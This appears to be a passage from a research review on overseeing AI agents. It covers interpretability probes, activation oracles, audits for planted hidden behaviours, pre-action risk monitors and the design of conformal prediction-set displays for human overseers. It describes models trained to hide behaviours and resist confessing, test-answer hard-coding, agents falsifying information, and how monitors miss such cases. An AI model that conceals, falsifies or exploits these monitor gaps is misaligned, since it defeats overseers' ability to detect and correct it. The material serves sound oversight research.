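The agent may not even use the property that the probe detects, which is why Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations to see whether the model's answers changed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe another check, in which researchers remove the information that the probe reads and see what changes. For a linear probe with weights w, they replace the activations h with

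h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

which takes away the part of h that lies along the probe's direction. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and the probe has nothing left to read. If the model then behaves differently, it was probably using the information, although the removal may have damaged other concepts too. If nothing changes, the model may still have the same information elsewhere.

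Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for choosing which cases to examine more closely, but not for judging whether a model is safe. Their view supports investigating an agent when "concealing" appears in the prediction set, but it doesn't support letting the agent continue because the set contains only "following instructions".

Correcting concepts in a bottleneck model helps only if people fix more predictions than they spoil. Suppose the model gets the concept "the user asked for it" wrong in 20 of 100 cases. A person who fixes half of those errors but wrongly changes 5% of the 80 correct predictions leaves 14 errors. If they wrongly change 15%, they leave 22, two more than the model made alone.

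An overseer can check whether the user asked for a transfer by reading the request, but has no equally direct way to check the concept "concealing". An experiment in which researchers replace wrong concepts with the true labels would leave out this difficulty, because it would measure the model's gain from perfect corrections. An overseer needs to know how much the model gains from the corrections people actually make.

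### Predicting what would change a model's behaviour

Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave AI investigators no clear gains. The original study, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), also tested two other tools and found that none of the three helped.

They began with odd things that models do in response to ordinary requests. When asked to explain a script, for example, Gemma-3-27B described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs caused the problem. When an AI investigator changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

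The researchers turned experiments like this into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also query one of these tools up to five times:

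| Tool | What each query returned |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | an answer to a question about the activations in a chosen passage |
| Natural-language autoencoder | a description in words of the activations at up to 32 positions in the text |
| Sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once | the 15 most active features at up to 32 positions, each with a short description |

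Claude predicted no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools did affect Claude's predictions. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as generating a number "between min and max", which helped Claude identify the names as the cause. But in other cases the output was misleading or left out what mattered, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which Claude could already see in the conversation, but rarely described one as causing the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit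 did change the behaviour.

A prediction set such as {failing, concealing} lists states the agent might be in, but it too leaves out what led to them and what the agent would do if the overseer changed its instructions.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. A developer might report that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it regarded the bypass as illegitimate, and the study suggests that readouts provide little evidence for that. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive and separating what a tool found from what anyone could have learned by reading the transcript.

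Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting explanations rather than confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural-language autoencoder to suggest explanations. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

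These results don't transfer directly to people. Claude can read a whole conversation carefully, so a tool that adds nothing for Claude might still help an overseer who has only skimmed it. But Claude could also work through thousands of tokens of tool output for each claim, which a person couldn't do at every step of an agent's work. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues think models may represent more sophisticated behaviour more clearly, which would make it easier for the tools to detect. Claude also only had to predict the effect of an edit, not decide whether to stop an agent.

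A readout may also help some readers and mislead others. In another part of the study, the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If people respond the same way, a display could look useful in a trial with beginners even though it would make experts' decisions worse.

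### Searching for hidden behaviour

Interpretability tools have done better when investigators search for behaviour that researchers planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

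| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Forced openings to the model's replies, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Answers from a model whose activations the tool shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

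Five of the tools used the model's internals. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models given a stronger form of training against confessing.

Ten guesses is generous, since an organisation would have to check each one. Even with the best tool, the list of guesses left out the true behaviour in 42% of investigations.

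In one case, a vague readout still helped. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the investigator then succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two tools that only prompted the model, so it didn't need access to the model's internals.

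This comparison matters because Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues warn in *Pando* that many evaluations don't check whether prompting alone could have revealed the same behaviour. A tool that appears to read a model's internals may only be eliciting information that the model would give in response to a prompt.

Useful evidence didn't always lead to a correct guess. When a model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems. The investigators still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. An overseer could likewise see a relevant concept without knowing what to check next.

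A tool can also draw attention away from other problems. Investigators that read the audit summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. They spotted models that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. The summaries came from conversations rather than activations, but a prediction set could have the same effect if overseers investigated only the states it listed.

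Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model. This shows that people can succeed with auditing tools, but four teams are too few to show which tools helped. Such exercises are also hard to repeat, because participants can't search for a behaviour they already know about.

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to read from a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it often appears there as a concept absent from the conversation. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look for active concepts that the text doesn't mention. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the conversation, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

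### When the tool misreads the activations

A tool that answers in ordinary sentences can appear to have more information about the agent than it does. How activation oracles are trained helps explain why. Anthropic's account, *activation oracles*, describes several kinds of training task. In one, the oracle answers yes/no questions about activations, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. In another, it receives an activation from one point in a text and predicts the words before or after that point.

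Training an activation oracle to predict nearby words teaches it to reconstruct text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracle's apparent successes to this ability, because the oracle paraphrases nearby words instead of reporting anything deeper about the model. Its answers were also often too vague to prove wrong, and when the researchers pushed for specifics, it confidently made them up.

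In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and gave the oracles activations from more layers. They describe the capability gains as marginal, although the oracles became much more pleasant to use. An overseer might therefore prefer the new oracles without making better decisions with them.

Further training on a particular model's activations can make an oracle worse at reporting some of what they encode. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models trained to avoid revealing a secret word. An ordinary oracle could recover the word from their activations, but oracles trained further on the activations of one of these models became worse at reporting that model's secret word. A concept missing from a readout may therefore still be in the activations.

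An overseer could handle such errors better if the oracle's confidence were accurate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared ways of measuring that confidence, using 6,000 samples per oracle. The best method was to ask the oracle repeatedly with varied prompts and count how often the most common answer came up. For Qwen3-8B, the average gap between this measure and the oracle's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points, compared with 25.5 for the probability the oracle assigned to its own answer. For a larger model, the gaps were 10.3 and 13.1 points.

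A designer could use these counts to build prediction sets. If an oracle answered "unsure" six times out of ten, "concealing" three times and "following instructions" once, a cut-off of 0.2 would give {unsure, concealing}. Calibrating the cut-off would still require steps where the true state is known. Even with valid coverage, the overseer couldn't tell whether the oracle had found signs of concealment in the activations or had reconstructed the conversation and guessed.

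More complex tools don't necessarily find more. In *Retrieval is Enough*, an AI investigator searched a database of texts and activations, formed hypotheses and tested them by building simple probes. It found and detected concepts better than activation oracles or investigators using sparse autoencoders, without needing a specially trained reader.

Developers already use readouts. Anthropic often includes them in its system card evaluations, and Karvonen and colleagues still think they can be valuable there because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. But most published cases don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the readouts added.

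### A monitor that rates an action in advance

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor that comes close to what an overseer would need. Before each step, it reads the agent's activations and predicts whether the agent needs to use a tool, such as a search or a database. If so, it rates the upcoming action as low, medium or high risk. Low-risk actions mostly look things up, medium-risk ones create or change something in a limited way, and high-risk ones include logging in, sending messages outside the system and running dangerous commands.

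The monitor averages the activations from the last 32 tokens before the action and passes them through sparse autoencoders. Two probes take the resulting features as input. The table shows the risk ratings for 987 tool-using steps with GPT-OSS 20B, one of the two models tested.

| Actual risk | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 |
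| High | 17 | 3 | 49 |

The probe's ratings were right 90.3% of the time, but a monitor that rated every action low would have been right 88.8% of the time. Unlike that monitor, the probe correctly flagged 49 of the 69 high-risk actions. It missed the other 20 and rated 17 of those low. An overseer who checked only the actions rated high would have let all 20 through.

About 71% of the high ratings were correct in this test, where 7% of actions were high-risk. If 1% of actions were high-risk and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the high ratings would be correct.

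One worked example from the study shows what a prediction set might add. When the agent looked up company accounts, the risk probe gave "low" a probability of about 0.99, so a cut-off of 0.2 would produce {low}. At a later step it gave 0.44 to "low", 0.48 to "medium" and 0.08 to "high", so the same cut-off would produce {low, medium}. The probe's uncertainty at this later step is probably weak evidence about risk, because the probe was trained only on steps that called for a tool and this one didn't. The longer set could still be mistaken for a sign of greater danger.

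The risk labels also limit what the monitor can reveal about an agent's intentions. Tatsat and Shater used groups of keywords to assign a risk level to the correct next action. If a system holds each tool call until someone has checked it, a simple program could search the call for the same keywords, so the monitor's main advantage is that it can warn before the agent has written the call.

Using sparse features made the readout easier to inspect, but it was less accurate than probes that read the activations directly when both were tested on held-out data from the same source. Tatsat and Shater kept the sparse features because an auditor can see which ones led to a warning. Some of the leading risk features for GPT-OSS have helpful labels, such as "password generation", but one is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would puzzle most auditors.

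They propose using the ratings to allow an action, send it to a person for review, run it in isolation or block it. They report no test with users, so the study shows that the activations contain a useful signal about risk, but not that using it would lead people to approve safer actions.

### What people do when they supervise agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) looks at developers who use software agents. According to the paper, research on how people oversee AI in real settings is just starting. Most earlier work was either conceptual or used controlled experiments in which people checked AI outputs in fairly artificial tasks. Such experiments can measure accuracy precisely, but they leave out much of what supervision involves, such as deciding when to check the AI's work.

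*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking the finished work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a computer. Such agents produce long records of their actions and reasoning. The researchers tried other displays and suggest adding an always-visible overview of what the agent has achieved so far. They also considered highlighting the relevant parts of the record, which would require a second AI to decide what was relevant. An overseer would then depend on that AI to highlight the step that went wrong.

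The participants all worked for one large technology company and had used agents before, so they may have known better than most people where to look for errors. The researchers simulated the display for part of the study, as in the trial with cardiologists, and caution that a working version could make mistakes. They found a strong effect on how confident people felt, on a scale from 1 to 7, but that alone doesn't show whether people found more errors.

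Help from an AI can also reinforce the mistakes people are supposed to catch. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave two groups long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. One group also received GPT-4's research plan for evaluating its own answer. The paper concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help people who know that an AI is usually right. A readout could pose the same problem for an overseer if it came from the model that produced the agent's work.

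### Approvals and alerts

Organisations can easily count how often overseers approve an agent's requests, but when harmful requests are rare, the approval rate is a poor measure of how well overseers catch them. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, an overseer who rejects exactly those 10 and one who rejects 10 at random both approve 99%.

Monitors are supposed to direct attention to the right cases, but reducing the number of alerts can be costly. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that falsified information while working under pressure. The probe for falsification scored a falsified case above an honest one about 98% of the time but, like Gao's monitor, it could still miss most problems at a strict alarm threshold:

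| False alarms per harmless step | Falsifying runs caught | Harmless 20-step runs with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56.8% | 33% |
| 1% | 18.9% | 18% |

The last column assumes that false alarms are independent. Halving the false-alarm rate per step would remove nearly half of the false alarms, but the probe would also catch only a third as many falsifying runs. A larger share of the remaining alerts would then be false, so the overseer would have less reason to take each one seriously.

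The researchers also probed a different model from the one that acted. The agent was a Gemini model, and they replayed its record through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The result shows that a probe on a second model can detect signs of falsification in the record, but it doesn't show what was going on inside Gemini.

Overseers who see only alerts can't discover what the monitor misses. Barez and colleagues propose a way to review the explanations that AI tools write about a model's internals. Experts would review a random sample, such as 5%, mixed with explanations that automated checks had flagged, without knowing which were which. Overseers could review agents' steps the same way, which would make them judge each step on its merits.

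However, a random sample often misses rare problems. If an agent takes 10,000 unflagged steps in a week and one in 1,000 is harmful, a 5% sample of 500 steps has about a 61% chance of containing no harmful steps. An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers are still paying attention would have to add staged problems to the sample. If some overseers saw a readout and others saw only the agent's record, the same staged problems could also show whether the readout helps.

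## Set size, grouping and timing of the display

Even with a coverage guarantee, the designer of a display must still make choices such as how long a set may get, which labels to treat differently, what to show beside them, and whether the overseer should answer before seeing the display. Researchers have tested some of these choices on people, but others only on datasets or simulated users.

### Sets that help some groups more than others

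In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 600 people on three tasks. Participants named the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, the occupation of a person described in a short biography, or the emotion in a recorded phrase. For each task, 50 people had no help, and three groups of 50 each saw a different kind of set, all with a target coverage of 90%.

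Ordinary conformal sets used one threshold for every case. Equalised sets used a separate threshold for each group of people in the data, so that every group had about the same coverage. The groups were age bands in the photograph task, and women and men in the other two tasks. The table shows how much each kind of set changed participants' odds of answering correctly, compared with no help.

| Task and group | Ordinary sets | Equalised coverage |
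|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices: women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices: men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

If people would get 60% of cases right alone, an odds ratio of 1.34 raises that to about 67%, and 0.91 lowers it to about 58%. The two ratios below 1 could easily be due to chance. But on all three tasks, equalising coverage widened the gap between the group that gained most and the group that gained least. The larger odds ratio divided by the smaller rose from 1.26 with ordinary sets to 1.51 with equalised ones on the photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 on the biographies, and from 1.01 to 1.28 on the voices.

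Set size may explain this. The photograph model was 22 percentage points more accurate on its best age group than on its worst, so a single threshold gave the harder groups lower coverage. Raising their coverage required adding labels to their sets, while the easier groups needed fewer. Equalising coverage cut the largest difference in coverage from 11.4 points to 2.6, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues had already found in 2024 experiments that people do best with short sets, especially those with one label, so equalising coverage gave the most useful sets to the groups that the model already handled best.

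Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size instead, because across the nine combinations of task and set, differences in size tracked differences in benefit much more closely than differences in coverage did. But on the biographies, the third kind of set, which aimed for a fixed average size, differed in size by only 0.01 labels between women and men, and the gap in benefit was still 1.34, about as wide as with equalised coverage. Similar set sizes may make equal benefit more likely, but they don't ensure it.

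*Beyond Procedure*, a follow-up by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), replaced the participants with language models, which made it easier to compare five methods on four tasks. On every task, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. Equalised coverage was the less fair option for both people and language models on the three original tasks, but the model results were a poor guide to how much less fair it was for people. On the voice task, equalising coverage raised the difference in benefit from 1% to 28% with people and from 11% to 79% with the models. On the biography task, the difference rose from 12% to 33% with people but only from 6.9% to 8.1% with the models. Such simulations can help researchers choose which displays to test on people, but they can't replace those tests.

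An overseer who supervises several kinds of agent could have the same problem. Suppose a probe works well on coding agents and badly on web-browsing agents. With one threshold for both, coverage might be 95% for coding agents and 85% for browsing agents, with average sets of 1.2 and 1.8 labels out of four. Equalising coverage at 90% might change the averages to 1.1 and 2.8. The overseer would then get even less guidance on browsing agents, where the probe is already less accurate.

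Equalising set size also has a drawback. Coverage would stay lower for the browsing agents, so their sets would omit the true label more often, and that label could be "concealing". The trials counted every wrong answer equally, so they can't show whether a shorter set is worth that risk. They also equalised coverage across groups of people, which doesn't guarantee coverage for each true label. An overseer still needs that guarantee to keep rare harmful states from disappearing from the sets.

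A compromise that did well in Liu and colleagues' simulations is to cluster labels of similar difficulty and calibrate one threshold for each cluster. For agents, this would mean using the same thresholds for coding and browsing, but different ones for labels that are easy for the probe and labels that are hard for it. On two of the tasks, using two clusters gave the most equal set sizes.

### Making sets shorter

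A common way to shorten sets is to penalise labels far down the ranking. Cresswell and colleagues used such a method, called RAPS, for the photographs and voices. Leaving out a random adjustment, RAPS gives each label the score

total probability of all labels down to and including this one + λ × (places below rank k),

and keeps the labels whose score is at or below a calibrated threshold. At the drawer step, the running totals are 0.55 for "following instructions", 0.80 for "unsure", 0.95 for "concealing" and 1.00 for "other". Without a penalty, a threshold of 0.96 would let in the first three. With λ = 0.2 and k = 2, the scores become 0.55, 0.80, 1.15 and 1.40. If recalibration moved the threshold to 1.05, only the first two would get in.

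The penalty would remove "concealing" while leaving overall coverage at its target. For the ordinary voice sets, automatic tuning chose a penalty of 10.49 for every place below the third, which is severe enough to rule out a fourth emotion in practice. Excluding low-ranked labels does little harm when the labels are emotions, but an overseer may care most about a label that usually ranks low.

A safer approach is to improve the scores themselves. MIT EECS's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* describes a method that makes several versions of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and combines the model's predictions for all of them. This made sets 10% to 30% smaller at the same coverage. The article's example of a set too large for a person to sift through has 200 possible species out of 10,000, and a 30% reduction would still leave 140.

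The direct evidence for this method comes from datasets. The closest evidence from people is the 2024 test in which slightly longer sets of emotion labels lowered accuracy by about two points. That result suggests that shortening sets helps, but none of the labels in the test was more dangerous to miss than the others.

### Keeping related labels together

Even a fairly short set can be hard to act on if its labels call for different responses. In an example from *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024), the ordinary conformal set for a photograph of a skin cancer listed nine conditions, some benign and some malignant. The paper's method produced a set of five, all malignant.

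The designer first defines a penalty for each possible set, such as the number of disease categories it covers. The method then ranks labels by adding them to a set one at a time, favouring probable labels that don't add a new category. Ordinary calibration determines where to stop, so the 90% guarantee still holds. The tests used photographs, including some of skin conditions, and no doctors made decisions with the sets. Penalties were often much lower than with standard sets, in some cases by 60% to 75%.

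A mixed set, whose states call for different responses, can be more informative than a tidy one, whose states call for the same response. If a model can't distinguish a benign condition from a malignant one, the doctor should know that and order a test. Similarly, {following instructions, unsure} is tidy because an overseer might let the agent continue in either state, but {following instructions, concealing} gives the overseer a reason to investigate. A method that prefers tidy sets could drop "concealing" because it makes the set mixed. Marginal coverage wouldn't prevent this if concealment were rare, because it is averaged over all cases.

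den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, shorten the display by replacing related labels with the category they belong to. Their method looks for the set with the lowest value of

number of items shown + β × number of basic labels those items cover,

while keeping the coverage guarantee. Suppose a tool recognises four kinds of honest mistake by an agent, and the ordinary set lists three of them. The alternative is to show the single category "honest mistake", which covers all four. With β = 0.5, the three labels cost 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the category costs 1 + 2 = 3, so the category wins. With β = 3, the costs are 12 and 13, so the overseer sees the three labels.

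On photographs with 1,000 possible labels, grouping labels cut the average display from 11.0 items to 3.7, but raised the number of basic labels covered from 11 to 86. The grouped sets were easier to read partly because they ruled out less. The researchers compared 500 random examples and preferred the grouped sets for 57% of the texts and 71% of the photographs. However, they were rating their own method and could tell which sets it had produced. They also recorded only their preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that grouping improves decisions.

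A category is safe to show an overseer only if all its labels require the same action. Replacing {failing, concealing} with "problem" would save one word, but it would hide the difference between an agent that needs help and one the overseer may need to stop.

### Giving severe labels more weight

A designer can also make it easier for a severe label to enter the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* scores each label by

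weight × probability in this case / how common the label usually is,

and keeps labels whose score is high enough. The designer chooses a larger weight for labels that matter more. Even without extra weight, the division favours rare labels. Suppose agents follow instructions in 80% of steps, are unsure in 13%, conceal something in 2% and do something else in 5%. At the drawer step, the scores are then 0.69 for "following instructions", 1.9 for "unsure", 7.5 for "concealing" and 1.0 for "other". "Concealing" moves from third place to first because the probe's 15% is far above its usual rate.

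In tests on plant photographs, the method gave extra weight to 33 at-risk species out of 1,081. Coverage of those species rose, the sets grew slightly, and coverage of other species didn't noticeably change. Larger sets could be a bigger problem for an overseer, because one extra label makes little difference among a thousand species but can double a set when there are only four labels.

Setting a separate threshold for each label can make prediction sets very large when many labels are rare. The same plant tests compared several ways to balance coverage of rare species against set size, all aiming for 90% coverage overall.

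| Method | Average set size | Species covered less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate threshold for every species | 780 | 0 |

Mixing the thresholds, with 99% of the weight on each species' own threshold and 1% on the common one, also cut the average set from 780 labels to 7.6. Mixing can lower the guaranteed overall coverage from 90% to 80%, but measured coverage stayed near 90% in the tests. The study tested only simulated users, and those who picked a label at random did badly with the long sets.

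An agent's overseer may need a separate threshold for only one or two severe labels. Suppose the designer lowers only the threshold for "concealing", from 0.20 to 0.10. At the drawer step, where the probe gives "concealing" 0.15, the set becomes {following instructions, unsure, concealing}. Lowering a threshold can only add labels to a set, so coverage can't fall for any label. But it creates more work for the overseer, who in this invented example of 10,000 steps reviews every step whose set contains "concealing".

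| Probability of "concealing" | Concealing steps | Other steps | Reviewed at 0.20? | Reviewed at 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | 60 | 90 | yes | yes |
| From 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 21 | 129 | no | yes |
| Under 0.10 | 19 | 9,681 | no | no |

The lower cut-off raises the number of reviews from 150 to 300 and the number of concealing steps reviewed from 60 to 81. That is about seven extra reviews for each additional concealing step. If a review takes ten minutes, the extra reviews take 25 hours.

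With the losses used earlier, 5 for an investigation and 100 for missed concealment, the 150 extra reviews add a loss of 750 and could prevent losses of 2,100. They reduce the total loss if they uncover more than 36% of the concealment in those steps. But if the probe's probabilities were too high and only 5 of the 150 steps involved concealment, even perfect reviews would prevent losses of only 500, less than the 750 they add. The designer therefore has to check how often steps near the cut-off involve concealment, as well as how many concealing steps the sets cover.

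The case for this design is based on calculation, and Kiyani and colleagues' theoretical results also support building sets around the decision maker's payoffs. Neither accounts for how people react when more of the warnings they see are false. In the example, 40% of the original reviews find concealment but only 14% of the extra ones do, which could make an overseer less careful.

### Order, probabilities and simple flags

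Hullman and colleagues point out that calibrated probabilities, unlike a plain set, let people weigh errors according to their own priorities. At the drawer step, an overseer who sees "concealing: 0.15" can weigh that probability against the effort of investigating.

The trials with people don't show how much ordering the sets or adding probabilities would help. All the sets in Zhang and colleagues' trial were ordered and had no scores, and the sets in the 2025 trials had no scores either.

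The order of the labels doesn't affect coverage, but it may affect which one people choose. Ordering by likelihood would put "concealing" last in the new three-label set. The radiologists who saw ranked lists in an earlier trial usually kept the first diagnosis even when it was wrong, so an overseer might also stop at the first label, "following instructions". Ordering by severity would avoid this but could make concealment seem more likely than it is. Showing the probabilities would reduce this risk if they were accurate, but MIT EECS notes that a model's stated probabilities often aren't.

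More options also take more effort to consider. In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026), people who used a tool that offered several candidate texts for a peer review found the choice helpful but said it added to their cognitive load. The researchers then used conformal prediction to vary the number of candidates, calibrating it on the ones people had picked. This makes sense for writing, where the goal is to match the user's preference. But an oversight tool calibrated on the labels overseers had picked would produce sets designed to contain their usual answer, even for cases they usually get wrong.

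A simple flag takes the least effort to read, but the designer has to decide what triggers it. It could depend on the number of labels in the set or on whether the set contains a severe one:

| Set | Flag based on length | Flag based on severity |
|---|---|---|
| {following instructions} | clear | clear |
| {following instructions, unsure} | unsure | clear |
| {concealing} | clear | investigate |
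| {following instructions, unsure, concealing} | unsure | investigate |

The length-based flag is dangerous on its own because it marks {concealing} as clear. It can also affect some kinds of agent more than others. If a probe works poorly on browsing agents, nearly all their steps could be marked "unsure", and the overseer would learn little from the flag about any of them. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Tasar to compare how often such a rule refers cases from different groups to another process, such as a person. In that study, the system decided cases with one-label sets and referred the rest. The study simulated the other process by assigning labels at random, so the results can't show how well people would handle those cases.

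The severity-based flag fits the overseer's decision better, but it is just an alarm with a threshold for "concealing", which a probe can provide without a prediction set. The set adds something only if its other labels help the overseer decide what to check. They plausibly do when the labels are "failing" and "concealing", since an error message in the agent's record might explain "failing" but not "concealing".

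### Asking for the overseer's judgement first

An overseer who answers before seeing the prediction set can record a suspicion that the set would otherwise lead them to drop. This is a good argument for asking for their answer first, but the experiments covered so far provide little direct support for it.

In the counting experiment that Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues published in 2026, everyone answered before seeing the AI's set, so the experiment can't show whether answering first made people more accurate. A fair test would have to assign some people to see the set before answering. Even after answering first, some people gave up a right answer that the AI had left out of its set.

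The 2025 method in which the AI revises a person's own list also requires asking the person first. Noorani and colleagues point out that people may change how they make their lists once they get used to the AI. They could list more labels to be safe, trusting the AI to remove the wrong ones, or fewer, expecting it to fill the gaps. Either change would make the new cases unlike the calibration cases, so the guarantee might no longer hold. Correcting for this requires the true label after each case, which overseers often lack.

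Answering before seeing the display also takes time. An overseer who supervises 300 steps a day and spends 20 seconds on each first judgement would spend 100 minutes on them. Asking about only one step in ten would cut that to 10 minutes. But if the overseer were asked only about steps the probe flagged, the question itself would be a hint, and the answer would no longer be independent. Adding an equal number of randomly chosen steps would weaken the hint but take another 10 minutes.

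Overseers also have to be willing to answer before every display. If they aren't, they could enter "following instructions" each time just to see the display, and the records would wrongly appear to contain independent judgements. Letting people request the display when they want it would be less of a burden, but it could make them more likely to believe an accusation, as it did in the 2024 lie-detection experiment.

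### When to show nothing

Some sets are too long to be worth showing. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the longest sets were no better than no help. A designer could withhold such sets without losing much. Of 25,000 ordinary photographs outside the trial, 1,179, or about 5%, fell in the band with the longest sets. Withholding those sets would have left coverage for the remaining photographs at about 96%, almost unchanged.

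Withholding long sets can lower coverage in other settings, because long sets often contain the true label more reliably than short ones. Suppose a tool's sets contain the true label at 900 of 1,000 steps, which is 90% coverage. If the tool withholds 200 long sets, 196 of which contain the true label, then 704 of the remaining 800 do, and coverage falls to 88%. The designer should report coverage for the sets that overseers see.

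Another option is to cap the length of the sets and let the guaranteed coverage vary. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, backward conformal prediction, on language models. Even with the cap, its sets were on average 21% to 49% longer than ordinary ones across the four tasks, and the models' accuracy improved less than with the other methods.

Length is also a poor guide to whether a set should be withheld when there are only a few labels. The set {following instructions, unsure, other} contains three of the four labels, but it rules out "concealing", the one the overseer fears most. The set {unsure, concealing} is shorter but leaves the overseer with a harder decision. The case for withholding a set is clearest when it contains all four labels, because it then rules nothing out.

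Even then, the overseer needs to know that the tool has no useful reading for that step. Like the clinicians who left more conditions untreated when an AI system withheld its advice, overseers could miss more problems. They could take a blank space as an all-clear. A message such as "no usable reading: check the agent's record" would at least give them a next step, but a designer would have to test whether overseers then check the record or let the agent continue.
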